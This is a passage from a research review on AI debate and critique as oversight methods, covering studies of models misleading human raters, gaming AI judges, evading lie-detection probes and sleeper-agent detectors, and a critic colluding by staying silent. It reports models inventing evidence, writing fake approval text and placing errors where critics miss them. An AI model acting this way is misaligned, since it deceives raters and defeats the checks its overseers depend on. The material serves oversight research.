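Better theorems alone would not settle this dispute, because it is partly about what institutions can do. For prover-estimator debate to work, a developer would still have to train an honest estimator and collect human judgments without large systematic errors. Irving's research programme rests on the assumption that developers can do this. If Yudkowsky is right about institutions, developers could have a sound debate method and still fail to meet its conditions.

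## Do results change when outputs mislead on purpose?

A critic doesn't need to know why an output is wrong to refute it. It can cite page 19 to show that the date for the bridge is wrong, whatever led the model to write it. But a model that misleads on purpose can choose an error that the critic tends to overlook, and a critic built from the same model may leave the error out of its comments.

There is little evidence on either danger. Most experiments used models' ordinary mistakes, errors people had planted, or wrong answers that experimenters told a debater to defend. Kenton and colleagues told models to deceive and then trained them, which mostly removed the deception. However, the judge was an AI model, and telling a model to deceive is a weak substitute for the model having its own goal.

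### Three ways to get the date wrong

Suppose three models each write that a bridge opened in 1887. The first made an honest mistake, swapping two digits while copying 1878. The second was unsure of the year and had no aim to mislead, but it gave an exact date and a supporting quotation because approval training had taught it that raters like them. The third had found the right year but wrote the wrong one on purpose, to make the bridge look new enough to pass a safety rule.

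| Cause of the error | What the rater sees | What a critic needs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A wrong year in ordinary text, often with nothing to support it | The town history, and enough care to compare the dates |
| Approval training | A wrong year with a confident explanation and the real quotation from page 4 | The same, plus the ability to explain why the quotation misleads |
| Deliberate deception | Possibly the same text, or an error wherever the critic is least likely to look | The same, plus the ability to find flaws chosen to escape it, and a reason to report them |

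A rater usually can't tell from the text whether a false output is a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It may instead have adopted the false belief, or learned the sentence as a reflex.

*Machine Bullshit* turns this relation into a number. Let p be the probability that a model gives a statement in a multiple-choice question, and let y be 1 if the model tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user the statement is false. The study's Bullshit Index is

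1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and y. Suppose a model gives some statements a 90% chance of being true and an equal number a 10% chance. If it asserts all the likely ones and denies the rest, r is 1 and the model is sincere, even if its probabilities are badly wrong. If it does the reverse, r is −1 and it is lying systematically. The index is 0 in both cases, because the claims depend entirely on what the model treats as true. If it asserts likely and unlikely statements equally often, r is 0 and the index is 1, which means that the model is indifferent to the truth.

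The same study shows how approval training can produce this indifference. A Llama 3 model acted as a shopping assistant for users who wanted a certain feature, and only the assistant could see whether the cheapest product had it. After training for user satisfaction, the assistant claimed the feature was present in 84.5% of cases where it had no information, up from 20.9%, and in 67.9% of cases where its information showed the feature was missing, up from 11.8%. The model could still identify the facts almost as well as before training, but it had largely stopped reporting them.

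Some of those claims would count as lies under Cooney and colleagues' definition, although nobody had rewarded lying as such. The boundary between approval training and deliberate deception is therefore not sharp, and it may shift during training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated situations.

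### Convincing errors that nobody asked for

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how approval training affects human raters. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

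The reading model learned from either a reward model trained on human verdicts about arguments in the same task or one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. For code, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot had mostly tried a few simple inputs.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. On the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. On the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

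| Human raters | Reading, reward from the same task | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Wrong verdicts overall, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts overall, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after model training, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. Lack of effort doesn't explain the extra mistakes. The readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds instead of 540). At least 71% of raters in each setting made more mistakes after training, so a few gullible raters didn't cause the result either.

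The trained reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. On a question about scientific publishing, it invented economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing.

The programming model learned to write wrong programs that could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which led raters to rely on tests instead of following the logic.

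When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for real correctness, the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the models learned to mislead because of the flawed reward, not because of reinforcement learning alone.

### Why the deception detector failed

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Other researchers had used such a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model they had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They subtracted the model's activations when it affirmed being a helpful AI from its activations when it denied this, then measured how far the activations for new outputs pointed in the resulting direction.

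The probe scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent, meaning it had a 99.3% chance of ranking a random flawed program as more suspicious than a random sound one. The best of many versions of the probe did little better on the programs from approval training than the 50% expected from guessing.

A likely reason is that a trigger switches the sleeper agent from normal work to sabotage, and the probe can detect that switch. The other model wrote correct and incorrect programs in the same mode, always to pass simple tests, so its activations may have held no sign of bad intent. Wen and colleagues conclude that a method that detects deception built in by researchers may fail on misleading behaviour that arises by accident.

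A critic could still find such an error by reading the program, but Wen and colleagues did not test this. They point out that most studies of AI help for raters had not used misleading errors. They name as an exception the 2022 work by Saunders and colleagues, which included deliberately misleading summaries.

### What a re-examination found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the reading results. They examined the code and found that neither the model nor its reward model had the information to tell right answers from wrong ones. The training program cut each story after 482 tokens (word fragments), about a tenth of the average story's length, which left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the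 story.

In these conditions, a model can't learn which answers are right, so it can raise its reward only by sounding correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argued for whichever option had that letter.

They then reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, the full stories and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. Another run kept the newer model but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed near 50% but still did not fall as the reward rose. The full stories therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or another change stopped the decline.

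The flaws were milder on the programming task. The training program cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on code, so the rise in false positives there, from 29.6% to 47.9%, is probably the more reliable result.

The original team replied in an online version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies cut long texts to save computing power, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check it. They say intention is a matter of degree and still maintain that the deception was unintended.

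Both sides agree that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, so the finding that raters accepted more wrong outputs still stands. It is uncertain how often ordinary training creates such outputs. The reading experiment is best seen as a worst case, in which the reward depends on persuasion alone.

### Debaters who did not choose their lies

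Most debate experiments make one debater defend an assigned wrong answer, which tests none of the three causes directly. A capable debater can often work out that the answer is false, so defending it is not an honest mistake. The debater also doesn't choose the question or the answer, whereas a deceiver would pick a question on which the truth is hard to prove and a false answer that is hard to refute.

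Assigning answers to debaters makes the judge's task harder in one respect, because every debate includes a committed advocate for a falsehood, which is far less common with an ordinary assistant. But it can also make the task easier, since the assigned falsehood may be weaker than one a deceiver would choose, and the model may defend it badly. *AI debate stability addressing self defeating responses* notes that developers had trained most of the models in an earlier debate study not to deceive, which may have made the results look too good.

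When debaters choose their own answers, as in the tests by Elasky and Nakasako, their wrong answers are mostly unintentional. Shi and colleagues showed human raters deceptive messages from chatbots, but without a critique or debate.

### Does lying pay?

Even if current models rarely lie, researchers can measure whether a form of oversight would reward lying. The measure from Sudhir and colleagues, which they call the agent score difference, does this:

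ln(p_true) − ln(p_false).

If the judge gives the truthful adviser's answer a probability of 80% and the lying adviser's answer 60%, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. Telling the truth earns more, so training on these verdicts would favour honesty. If the judge instead gave the lying adviser's answer 90%, the difference would be about −0.12 and training would favour lying.

A judge who believes every claim can be accurate but still scores 0 here, because p_true and p_false are both 1. Such a judge gives even a truthful adviser no incentive to stay truthful.

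Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with stronger AI models as advisers and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some advisers also had a calculator. For these results, they replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which gives a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the AI judge had | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| No adviser | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
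| Consultancy | 0.28–0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37–1.42 |

When the judge has no adviser, a model gets the most reward by giving the answer the judge already believes. This worked well here because the judge could solve many of the problems, and debate improved on it only slightly. Consultancy did much worse than a single argument, and Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. The experiment was small, and they present it mainly as a demonstration.

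An average can also hide the cases a deceiver would exploit. Suppose truth-telling earns 0.5 more than lying on nine questions out of ten, while lying earns 1 more on the tenth. The average difference favors truth-telling by 0.35, but a model gets the highest total score by telling the truth nine times and lying once. Sudhir and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the worst cases as well. They also warn that their measure simulates deception by prompting models to lie, so it relies on the models lying convincingly.

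### Training models that were told to mislead

In their August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues tested whether training would remove such an instruction. They used the same setup as in their main mathematics experiment, in which one model plays both solver and critic, and a weaker AI judge votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remaining share.

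The researchers told the solver to work out the right answer in hidden reasoning, then plant one subtle error that changed the final result. In some runs, they also told the critic to mislead the judge by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones.

At first, the solver followed its instruction to give wrong answers, and its accuracy was very low. It deceived poorly, jumping to conclusions that its own working did not support, and in one case it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." As training continued, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and its peak accuracy came close to that of a solver with ordinary instructions. This happened with and without a critic, but the peak was higher and the judge's verdicts stayed more reliable with a critic instructed to be honest.

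Kenton and colleagues suggest that the solver convinced the judge more easily with a correct solution than with a false one. Correct solutions did better on the agent score difference, so training favoured them.

The misleading critic did not improve in the same way. The researchers tested it only with a weakened judge, which had no hidden reasoning and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. Early on, the critic often missed blatant errors or conceded that flawed mathematics was right. Later, it invented arithmetic mistakes and bluffed, and the judge believed it, which training did not correct.

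The rewards suggest why.

| Solution | What the researchers told the critic to do | What earned the critic more reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Defend it | Persuading the judge to reject it |
| Correct | Attack it with an invented flaw | Persuading the judge to reject it |

The instruction to deceive conflicted with the reward only when the solution was wrong. On correct solutions, both pushed the critic to invent flaws, so training did not discourage this. A critic with ordinary instructions also made up quotations with the weakened judge, so the false critiques may be due more to the judge's weakness than to the instruction.

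The solver still became about as accurate as it did with an ordinary critic, even though the judge's verdicts were worse. This result is encouraging for training but much less so for rating, where people use each verdict directly and an invented flaw can make a rater reject a correct output.

### What a prompt leaves out

Kenton and colleagues call prompted deception a relatively mild stress test. When the researchers told the solver to deceive, the instruction appeared in the training problems themselves, so the solver lost reward each time it obeyed and failed to convince the judge. Learned deception might appear less regularly. A sleeper agent whose trigger never appears in training would act like an honest solver throughout, so there would be no deception for the reward to penalize. Nobody has yet tested debate training on sleeper agents, and Kenton and colleagues leave this to future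 work.

Research on lie detectors provides indirect evidence that the lies models tell when prompted to are a poor guide to the lies they are trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behaviour. Some did badly on mathematics questions in English, performed normally in other languages, and denied the difference when asked. Their written reasoning showed that the deception was deliberate.

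Three detectors that read activations or word probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 when Cooney and colleagues prompted the underlying models to lie. On models trained to lie, these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the models' reasoning, scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the truth.

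Detectors can also succeed on prompted lies for the wrong reason. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on models playing a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes responded to whether the model was following instructions or how likely its wording was, rather than to whether the statement was true.

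These failures do not carry over directly to a critic, because it reads the output, not the activations. But they show that a safeguard that looks strong against prompted deception can do little better than guessing when the deception was trained into the model.

Better tests are hard to build because researchers can't confirm that a model is lying without evidence that it knows the truth. Finding that evidence is itself a form of lie detection. As Cooney and colleagues point out, this means experimenters can only use models whose lies someone can already detect in at least one setting.

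*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026) reported little or no benefit from debate over a lone AI judge in detecting sabotaged research.

### Errors that the critic will miss

A deceptive model that can predict a critic's comments can put its error where the critic is unlikely to find it. Suppose a summary has ten statements that the model could falsify. The critic catches 90% of errors in nine of them but only 10% of errors in the tenth, perhaps because checking it means comparing two distant pages. If honest mistakes fall evenly across the statements, the critic catches 82% of them. If the model always falsifies the tenth statement instead, the same critic catches only 10% of its errors.

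A copy of the critic could probably predict which false summaries the critic would struggle to fault. In its hidden reasoning, it could draft several, criticise each one, and submit the one with the weakest criticism. A developer who had measured the critic on honest mistakes would expect it to catch four errors in five, but it might catch fewer of the errors chosen this way.

Experiments have tested only part of this argument. People chose hard-to-find flaws for the misleading summaries and the CriticGPT code, and critiques still helped human raters with the summaries, so critiques can help against some deliberately chosen flaws. But the people who planted the flaws were not copies of the critic and could not practice anticipating its response thousands of times. Kenton and colleagues told their solver to plan its error in hidden reasoning, but it stopped deceiving before it became good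 at it.

A model can make errors that a checker misses without intending to mislead. In the study by Wen and colleagues, programs passed the raters' tests because training had favoured programs that did. A deliberate deceiver, however, could adapt to a new critic without further training, or behave well until an error mattered. If it misled raters in one output out of 1,000, an audit of 100 random outputs would have about a 10% chance of including a misleading one, and average accuracy would hardly change.

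### A critic that stays silent

The critic may also find the error and not report it. This is a particular concern when the critic and the answering model are copies of the same model, because a goal that leads one to deceive could lead the other to help hide the error. They need not exchange messages, since the critic only has to recognise an error it would have planted itself and criticise something else.

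A critic's silence can mislead a rater more than having no critic. Suppose 80 of 100 summaries are correct. Both critics in the table wrongly object to 8 of those 80, but only the honest critic objects to any of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Honest critic | Colluding critic |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 20 wrong summaries | 16 | 0 |
| Objections to the 80 correct summaries | 8 | 8 |
| Summaries with no objection | 76 | 92 |
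| Share of those that are correct | 95% | 78% |

A rater who has learned from honest critics will be 95% sure of a summary that draws no objection. With the colluding critic, every objection she sees is false, and when she sees none she should be only 78% sure of the summary, slightly less than the 80% she could have assumed without help.

Debate is supposed to prevent this by rewarding the critic for exposing its opponent. The runs by Kenton and colleagues give that idea some support, since the misleading critic conceded errors early in training and attacked the solver later. The reward can therefore overcome silence caused by a prompt. It is debatable whether it can also overcome a goal that the model acquired in training. A model with such a goal might attack its copy whenever it expected a reward, then keep quiet once raters were using it on real outputs.

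A developer could use a different model as the critic. It is less likely to share the goal of the model that wrote the misleading output, although two models with similar training might still share one. Planting flaws in outputs to see whether the critic reports them is an easier check, but it mainly detects critics that can't find errors. A critic that hides errors on purpose could report the planted ones if it recognised the test, and still not report errors in outputs written by another copy of itself.

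## Do assisted judgments hold up when models are trained to win them?

Most experiments on critiques and debate test a judge on a fixed set of outputs. In training, the judge's verdicts become rewards, and the answering model changes its outputs to get more reward. If developers also train the critic, it learns what makes the judge reject an output, which may not be a real flaw. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model gains reward by exploiting a judge's weaknesses.

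Kenton and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems with an AI judge, debate training kept the solver from hacking the judge and made it slightly more accurate. But they had to limit the length of the critiques, because otherwise the critic hacked the judge instead.

### How good verdicts can become bad rewards

Suppose a model answers 70% of problems correctly and makes an ordinary mistake in 29%. In the remaining 1%, it gives a wrong answer and adds the note "A second examiner has confirmed this." The judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 20% of ordinary wrong ones and every wrong answer with the note. The judge is right on 86% of these outputs, and a tester would hardly notice the problem with the note.

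The table applies the e^(βr) rule of idealised RLHF to this model, where r is the share of each kind of answer that the judge accepts. A larger β means stronger training.

| β | Correct answers | Wrong answers with the note | Average reward | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 1% | 0.70 | 86% |
| 10 | 96% | 4% | 0.90 | 87% |
| 20 | 90% | 10% | 0.91 | 81% |
| 40 | 56% | 44% | 0.94 | 51% |
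| 60 | 15% | 85% | 0.99 | 13% |

Training first improves the model by removing its ordinary mistakes. After that, the model can increase its reward only by adding the note, and accuracy falls sharply while the reward keeps rising.

A critic can prevent the collapse without exposing the note every time. Suppose it convinces the judge to reject one in five answers that include the note. The judge then accepts 80% of those answers, compared with 90% of correct answers, so training makes answers with the note rarer.

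Even a judge that is often wrong can give a useful reward. If a critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones, correct answers still get a higher reward on average. But if the judge rejects everything, the model has nothing to learn from.

Models can still learn to fool a more capable judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models were trained against AI judges that reason before deciding. The models learned to write adversarial outputs that got high marks from a stronger judge and also scored well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark. Tricks learned against one judge can therefore work on others.

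### An earlier step with hidden texts

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* showed in 2024 that training debaters to win can help an AI judge. The debaters were copies of a small Llama 3 model, and they did the hidden-text task with QuALITY stories. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had trained on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Without that training, GPT-4 Turbo sided with a consultant 72% of the time.

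At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from each one to the end. Each speech's score was the judge's final confidence in that side. The debater learned to favour the speech with the higher score, which required no answer key.

With training, the debaters' estimated win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Consultants also became more convincing, and their win rate rose from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

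Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before training, while trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely statistically significant. The researchers also tested both with GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). This was less true of consultants (0.51), probably because they had learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

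Rebuttals seemed to have little influence on the verdicts. The researchers suggest that an opponent instead helps during training because an unsupported claim looks weak next to a well-supported one and so receives less reward.

The debaters defended assigned answers, so the experiment could not show whether debate training makes a model choose true answers more often.

### Debate training on mathematics

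Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2026 by having a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash both write and critique solutions to problems like those in an American mathematics competition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It could solve about 66% of the problems, slightly more than the larger model could at the start, but the larger model soon overtook it.

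The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, as in the team's runs with deceptive instructions. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
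| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

This share is uncertain because the 77.3% comes from a single training run. If the true peak were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. The researchers estimate a 99.9% chance that debate's true peak was higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

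The critic's effect after the peak matters more than the extra two points, because a developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training at the right moment. Without a critic, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off and the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before.

Debate training took more steps to reach its peak. Only half of the training data trained the model to write solutions, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

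### What the solver learned without a critic

Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also claimed authority, relied on unproved shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

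In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders, and assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over all combinations of remaining letters gives 704.

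The solver did not mention these cases. It filled the rest of its solution with made-up statements of approval, including "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws". Bob, the critic, took no part in this version. The judge repeated the solver's argument and accepted the answer.

Kenton and colleagues also tried two remedies without a critic, and both did worse than the ordinary baseline. Asking the solver for short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Having the judge choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This test was preliminary, but it is relevant to RLHF, which also relies on comparisons.

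Persuasion also seems to generalise more easily than mathematical skill. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from true answers did much better on those problems than on new ones, but the gap was far smaller for the model that learned from the judge. A likely reason is that the same trick can fool a judge on every problem, while a mathematical method works on only a few. If so, a model could learn to hack its judge everywhere from a small number of exploitable problems.

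### What the critic learned

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. The reward affected its behavior more than the prompt did, as was also the case for solvers that the researchers had told to give wrong answers.

The critic often pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. In one problem that asked for a minimum, the solver used the smallest value that one test allowed. The critic replied that this value could not occur, because an equation that needed three positive solutions would then have only one real solution. The judge checked the claim, agreed and rejected the answer.

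At other times the critic complained about harmless details, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority. In another case, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

These results depended on word limits. In preliminary runs without them, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. This may be because a solver that loses whatever it writes gets little information about which solutions are better.

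The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the reward for longer critiques. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, although critics allowed 150 words became more aggressive and used more bold text. A limit can also cut off a useful explanation, since some subtle errors take more than 150 words to describe. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

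The critic has an advantage because it writes after seeing the solution, while the solver must prepare for any objection. Kenton and colleagues accept this imbalance, and even some lying by the critic, because they plan to use only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of the truth. But they were not satisfied with the resulting critics, which used capital letters and announced "catastrophic" flaws.

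### Teaching a critic to convince the judge of the truth

A critic that always argues against the solution can earn reward for a false objection. Kenton and colleagues therefore tried keeping the solver fixed and rewarding a critic for being right according to the answer key.

In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it earned reward only if the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

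Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps an AI judge when the critic classifies answers better than the judge does and the judge checks the critic's claims. Training can make the critic better at classifying answers without making the judge more responsive to a true criticism.

### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

A judge that can't solve a problem has to rely more on what the debaters write. Kenton and colleagues tested this with the weakened judge from their deception runs. That judge often fell for the critic's bluffs when the solver could not reply.

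The weakened judge's verdicts stayed most reliable with a critique and the solver's rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with neither. With the rebuttal, the solver became almost as accurate under the weakened judge as it did under the ordinary judge with a single critique. Adding a rebuttal did not help the ordinary judge in preliminary runs.

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, rebuttals did not measurably improve single verdicts. They may be more useful in training, where a critic has time to learn to bluff and a solver needs a chance to expose the bluff. However, the rebuttals were not well argued, and the solver began to use bold text, capital letters and accusations even as the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

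### Why other experiments give a less favourable picture

At about the same time, another team trained a Qwen model to debate mathematics problems before a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When each side had two turns, the critic sometimes called a solution correct at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

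Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to easier problems. The Qwen model could solve and judge most of them before training, so the other team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Easy problems also give a critic fewer errors to find. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that wins only on real errors can earn an average reward of 0.05, and nearly all further reward has to come from false objections. The same critic can earn 0.30 if 70% of solutions are correct.

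The models and the rules differed too. The Gemini critic could reason at length before writing a short critique for the judge, while the Qwen critic had little room to reason but could write a critique several times as long. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The two results also differ less than they seem to, because the Gemini critic hacked its judge too when it had no word limit.

The Qwen solver could improve despite the bad verdicts because a judge that rejects many correct solutions can still reject wrong ones more often. The verdicts remained useful as training rewards long after they stopped being reliable for individual answers.

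In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment questioned whether the critic needs training at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 tasks (coding problems, puzzles and formal proofs) and 50 critiques of each solution. To imitate training, the researchers then favoured solutions that a weaker AI judge scored highly and, in some conditions, also favoured the critiques that lowered those scores most.

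On the coding problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, and it also reduced judge hacking on the proofs. But selecting the strongest critiques over ordinary ones barely changed accuracy on any of the three tasks. A rebuttal helped on code and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

One example shows how little checking the judge did. A solution used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two end points, the formula gives 6. The selected critique gave the correct number as 4, and the judge then put the probability that the solution was right at zero, compared with 59% after a weaker critique. Both the formula and the critique were wrong, because the correct number is 5: one move to the first end point, then an average of two round trips of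 two moves each. This judge answered with a single word and had no room to work through the calculation.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite view on training the critic. In their preliminary runs, debate with a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. Both findings can be true if an ordinary critic is good enough until the solver learns to get past it. Selecting among 50 existing solutions can only find tricks the model already produces, while reinforcement learning can develop new ones over many steps.

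Arcadia Alignment calls its result inconclusive. The sample was small, the estimates became noisier as selection grew stronger, and the critics had no hidden reasoning, so they often raised several false flaws before finding a real one. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique added little except on code with rebuttals. A developer might therefore gain more from several independent critiques than from a single highly persuasive one.

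### What carries over to human raters

Every judge in these experiments was an AI model, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gains would be with human judges. The basic risk still applies to human raters, because they also have weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit when it is trained to win their approval. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong programs after the model had been trained this way.

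The particular tricks that fool AI judges may not work on human raters. A rater would probably find it strange if a solution included text written as if she had said it, declaring the solution correct, and she might warn other raters. An AI judge that isn't updated during training makes the same mistake each time. But in ordinary RLHF, the reward model can't learn to detect a new trick either until developers collect more ratings.

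Word limits would make critiques quicker to read, but no experiment here shows whether they would protect raters from a critic trained to win. False objections do more harm to raters than to a developer who keeps only the solver, because they may lead raters to reject correct outputs. A critic for human raters should therefore also earn a reward for marking correct outputs as correct, and the 1 − r rule never gives that reward.

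People are also too slow to make every judgment. The mathematics experiment used eight votes for each solution. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to supply most rewards, because a single attempt at a long task can take millions of tokens. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

Mathematics may make debate look better than it would on other tasks, because a clear right answer gives the judge something definite to check. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones on questions of taste or value. But the mathematics task was also unusually hard for a judge in one respect, because only the final answer counted. Even after the critic found a faulty step, the judge still had to work out whether the answer happened to be right. A rater who also scores the reasoning could lower the solution's score as soon as she confirmed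 the faulty step.
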